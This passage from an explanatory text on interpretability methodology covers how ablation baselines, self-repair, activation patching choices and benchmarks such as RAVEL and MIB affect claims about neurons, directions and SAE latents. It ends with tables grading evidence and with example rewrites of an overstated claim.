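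The optimal constant depends on the dataset, as the mean does. If every test sentence had a plural subject, replacing the neuron's activation with the constant 6 would not hurt performance, and the neuron would look unimportant. The test inputs therefore have to vary in whatever information the unit is supposed to carry.

The best replacement also depends on how researchers use the result. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) grade a circuit by giving everything outside it the values from a paired input, such as the same sentence with different names. For the task with names in GPT-2, circuits chosen with this replacement came within 0.03 of the full model on their distance measure, compared with 0.29 and 0.30 for circuits chosen with mean and optimal ablation. They point out that this is expected when the selection method matches the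 test.

Setting a sparse latent to zero is less drastic than zeroing a neuron or the projection onto a direction, because the latent is already zero on most inputs. Neurons and projections generally have no such default value.

### Why a unit in use can look dispensable

An ablation can also understate a unit's importance, because the rest of the network can compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower the logit by 0.5 if later components don't respond. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which they call self-repair.

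Resample ablation on ordinary text revealed partial self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. In those cases, removing a head that had favoured the right token made the model more confident in that token.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling, not from a backup component. The model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length before computing the logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so everything left is scaled up. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the scaling rises by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. For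 one head in Pythia-160M, they found that zero ablation increased the scaling on all of the tokens where the head mattered most, and resample ablation increased it on 91% of them.

Another part comes from neurons that normally subtract some of what a head has added. If the head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama 7B, the most active repairing neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons did the repairing on different prompts, so there was no fixed set of neurons to ablate along with the head.

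A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a unit. Rushing and Nanda studied attention heads, but the same normalisation applies to neurons, directions and latents that affect the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation. They also think self-repair does limited harm to circuit searches, which only have to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will mostly affect borderline cases.

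Ablation can also overstate a unit's importance. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, while birds with permanent damage to the region soon recovered. The sudden silencing had upset downstream circuits, which made the region look more essential to singing than it was. Researchers who ablate a unit normally keep the network's weights fixed, so they see only the equivalent of sudden silencing.

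### How the other input and the metric affect patching

Patching takes a unit's new value from a real run of the model, but the researcher still has to choose that run and a measure of success. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that both choices can change which components look important.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" used causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time. With the usual noise added to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the effect of restoring the outputs peaked clearly around layer 16. When the subject was instead swapped for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", the peak hardly stood out. Across windows of different sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Hase and colleagues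 had also used noise to trace facts, which may have contributed to the poor match they found between tracing results and editing success.

Noise seems to damage more than just the information about the subject. In the task with names, the heads that copy a name normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they attended to the other name in the same way, but after noise they divided their attention between the two (0.26 and 0.21). When Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that direct this attention, the model's preference for the correct name recovered to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

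Probability is a risky metric for patching because it can't fall below zero. After the swap, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one head that is known to work against the right answer lowered it by 0.022, which was within the normal spread, so the test did not detect the head. The difference between the two names' logits has no such floor, and using it as the metric did reveal the head.

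The choice of which word to change affects which heads patching identifies. Changing the repeated name revealed at most one of the three main name-copying heads, while changing the other two names revealed all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words instead of adding noise, measuring logit differences, and patching single layers before trying several together. In their tests, patching several layers at once gave peaks up to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the separate effects.

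### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A unit is necessary for a behaviour, on given inputs and under a given ablation, if ablating it removes the behaviour. It is sufficient if patching its value into a run without the behaviour produces the behaviour. A circuit is sufficient in a related sense if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit is held at reference values. An intervention is specific if it changes the behaviour but leaves a stated list of other behaviours unchanged. This differs from the specificity of a latent's firing, which concerns only the inputs it fires on.

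Suppose either of two neurons, A and B, can make a model choose a plural verb. When both are active, ablating only one doesn't change the verb, so neither is necessary. Switching on A in a singular sentence produces a plural verb, so A is sufficient. When only A is active, ablating it changes the verb, so A is necessary there. If the plural verb instead requires both neurons, each is necessary, and neither is sufficient when both start inactive.

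Joshi and colleagues argue that patching results usually establish sufficiency, although papers often describe the patched components as "the mechanism". They endorse testing both sufficiency, by restoring a unit's value in a disrupted run, and necessity, by disrupting it in a normal run. Neither test rules out that other units would also pass.

A circuit can also outperform the full model by leaving out components that reduce the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues use separate measures for how well a circuit performs a task and how closely it matches the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a method whose circuits for the task with names had an average faithfulness of 2.43 in GPT-2, where 1 matches the model. Such circuits are more than sufficient for the behaviour, but they don't accurately reflect how strongly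 the full model prefers the right name.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to a model that refuses some requests, its three rungs are:

1. **Association.** Do the activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses? If so, refusal is decodable from that layer.
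2. **Intervention.** Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, though it may not be the only place that does, and the edit may fail on new kinds of prompt.
3. **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, would a given change to the activations have made it refuse?

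Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. For example, an average effect may not reveal what happens on individual prompts. If an edit makes a model refuse ten requests it had answered and answer ten it had refused, the refusal rate stays the same even though twenty responses changed.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for some claims about edits. Unlike a doctor, who can't both treat and not treat the same patient, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit and compare the answers. It is harder to decide what should stay fixed in the edited run, a problem they also raise. If later layers can respond to the edit, self-repair may hide what the unit contributed, but freezing those layers may put the model in a state that no input produces.

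They also recommend naming the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. "The importance of neuron 77" is too vague to be one. A usable estimand is "the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong verb on these 500 sentences when neuron 77 is set to its mean and later layers can respond". This specifies the unit, the replacement value, the inputs, the metric and what stays fixed, all of which can change the result.

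Even an accurate estimate supports a claim about mechanism only under further assumptions. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate dormant ones, and the metric captures the property of interest. They want papers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Comparing the result with whole-state patching can expose some dormant pathways, and repeating the test with another metric checks the third assumption.

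How precisely a test must single out a unit depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require identifying only the right subspace, while editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within that subspace.

### Comparing the units on the same tasks

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, compared different units by testing both the effect and the specificity of interventions on them. They took a prompt about Paris and replaced part of Llama 2 7B's activation with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. If the patched part carries only the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages the success rates on two sets of questions, those whose answers should change and those whose answers should not.

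MIB includes some of these questions about cities and adds other tasks. One is to find the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, and another is to find the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The score for these tasks is the share of patches that give the expected answer.

In both benchmarks, DAS learned a subspace for each property. A trained mask selected which coordinates of the activation to patch. RAVEL used a classifier to select SAE latents, while MIB used the same kind of mask as for coordinates. The MIB columns show averages over layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and the RAVEL columns show scores for the best layer. All scores are percentages.

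| What they patched | RAVEL, new entities | RAVEL, new prompts | MIB, continent | MIB, answer position | MIB, carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected latents | 48.6 | 46.8 | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 | 53 | 46 | 35 |

The ranking is the same in every column, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons as units of analysis. But they use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, and the coordinates in this table come from the residual stream, where the axes are mostly arbitrary. Losing to such axes is a poor result for SAEs, but neither comparison tested MLP neurons, so neither is evidence about them.

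The methods could patch many coordinates, latents or dimensions at once, so the scores don't describe single units either. In RAVEL, patching more at once generally increased the effect and reduced specificity.

The latents were at a disadvantage in RAVEL, where a classifier selected them for how well they predicted an attribute's value, such as "Europe", while the mask and DAS were trained on the model's answers after patching. MIB removed this difference, and the latents still did worse than the coordinates on all three properties in the table. However, MIB's SAEs were public, general-purpose dictionaries that weren't trained for these tasks. Huang and colleagues also caution that a dictionary with a large reconstruction error is less faithful to the model, a problem that the other methods they compared don't have.

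DAS has an advantage on this test because its training objective is almost the same as the test. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat its score as a target for methods that learn their units without such supervision. Testing on new cities or prompts guards against memorisation, but not against a dormant pathway or the inflated effects that some DAS objectives produce.

Researchers can normally check for such inflation by comparing the learned subspace with a patch of the whole activation, but these scores don't allow a direct comparison. The whole activation carries every attribute of Tokyo, so patching it also changes answers that should stay the same. A learned subspace can therefore score higher just by being more specific. A fair comparison would use only the questions whose answers should change.

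Specificity also depends on the training objective. Ordinary DAS trains only for the intended change, and patching its subspace for a city's continent also changed the time-zone answer 62% of the time. When Huang and colleagues also trained the subspaces to leave other attributes alone, the overall scores rose to 60.1 and 65.6. Country and language remained hard to separate with all five supervised methods, which suggests that the two are entangled in the model itself.

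Arad and colleagues report later results on MIB in which one team added nonlinear steps to DAS. The simpler version of this method raised the score for continent in Llama 3.1 8B from 75 to 84 and the score for country from 58 to 70. It scored 53 on the carried one, about the same as ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, as the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues could. The more complex version used its extra network only during training, which may reduce this risk, but higher scores alone can't show whether the variable was found or learned. An obvious control would be to apply the same training to a model with random weights.

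### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four types of claim about SAE latents. This version of their table extends the grades to neurons and directions and adds some of the controls discussed above.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to a concept | The label fits a few selected examples | The label predicts the unit's values on new examples, with and without the concept | The label also holds up on difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the unit from similar ones |
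| The unit predicts a behaviour | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | Good predictions on new kinds of data, compared with a probe that had the same information, with checks for confounding |
| The model uses the unit | The unit is active during the behaviour, or an edit without controls changes it | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | The effect exceeds that of matched units, with natural replacement values and tests of other pathways |
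| The unit can control a behaviour | A few successful examples | An average improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | An improvement over simple methods with equal tuning, on varied inputs and over long outputs |

Each grade applies to a particular claim under stated conditions, so a study can have strong evidence for one row and weak evidence for another.

The next table is about the third row, where the differences between the units matter most.

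| Unit | Intervention | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support | Controls required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Replace its value with its mean or its value on another input | The behaviour depends on this coordinate for the tested inputs | The neuron stands for one concept, or no other neuron would do | Random neurons from the same layer with similar activity; neurons that correlate strongly with it |
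| Direction | Replace the activation's projection with its value on another input | Changing the activation along this direction changes the behaviour | The model normally uses this direction, or it is the only one that works | Changes of the same size along other directions; whole-state patching |
| Latent | Change its value within the normal range on inputs where it fires | The behaviour depends on what this latent's decoder vector contributes | The model has a matching feature, or the concept is absent when the latent is silent | The reconstruction error left in place; same-sized changes to other latents; SAEs trained with new seeds |

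**Random units** show how much damage any similar change would do. One random set is too few, because its effect could be unusually large or small. With 99 sets, a researcher can rank the chosen set among them, and if it were no different from the others, it would come first only one time in a hundred. The random neurons should also be about as active as the chosen ones, since ablating a neuron near its replacement value does almost nothing. Comparing the chosen units with correlated neighbours tests whether they are interchangeable, and Cavus and colleagues included this test in their proposed standard for neurons.

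An intervention along a direction should be compared with interventions that use other vectors of the same size, because a large enough change in almost any direction will affect the output. Random vectors are a weak control, however. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction, so to a first approximation a random vector has about 1/64 of the effect of an equally long vector along the direction that most affects the output. A direction for an unrelated concept, estimated from the same activations, is a stricter control.

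The reconstruction error should stay in the activation. If an experiment has to delete it, researchers should compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one.

**Whole-state patching** helps to expose trained directions that work through a dormant pathway.

**Training SAEs with new seeds** shows whether a latent depends on one training run. If a similar latent appears in the new SAEs, the researcher should repeat the intervention on it, since a similar decoder vector doesn't guarantee the same effect.

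### One overstated sentence, corrected for each unit

Suppose a paper reports that "the model has a plural feature, which makes its verbs agree". A reader can't tell which unit the researchers changed or what they compared it with, and "makes" suggests that no other unit could do the same job. With invented numbers, and with the preference for the plural verb measured as a logit difference, the sentence could become one of these:

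- **Neuron:** "On 500 English sentences with plural subjects, setting neuron 412 in layer 17 to its mean over singular and plural sentences cut the average preference for the plural verb from 4.0 to 2.6, a larger fall than we got from any of 99 equally active neurons in that layer or from the ten neurons most correlated with it."
- **Direction:** "Replacing the projection onto one direction after layer 17 with its value from the singular version of each sentence cut the preference from 4.0 to 1.5, compared with 1.2 when we patched the whole activation; changes of the same size along directions for tense and sentiment had little effect, but we did not test whether other directions for number work equally well."
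- **Latent:** "On the 430 sentences where latent 8,210 fires, setting it to zero with the reconstruction error left in place cut the preference from 4.1 to 3.3, a larger fall than same-sized changes to other active latents caused, and we found a similar latent with a similar effect in four of five SAEs trained with new seeds."
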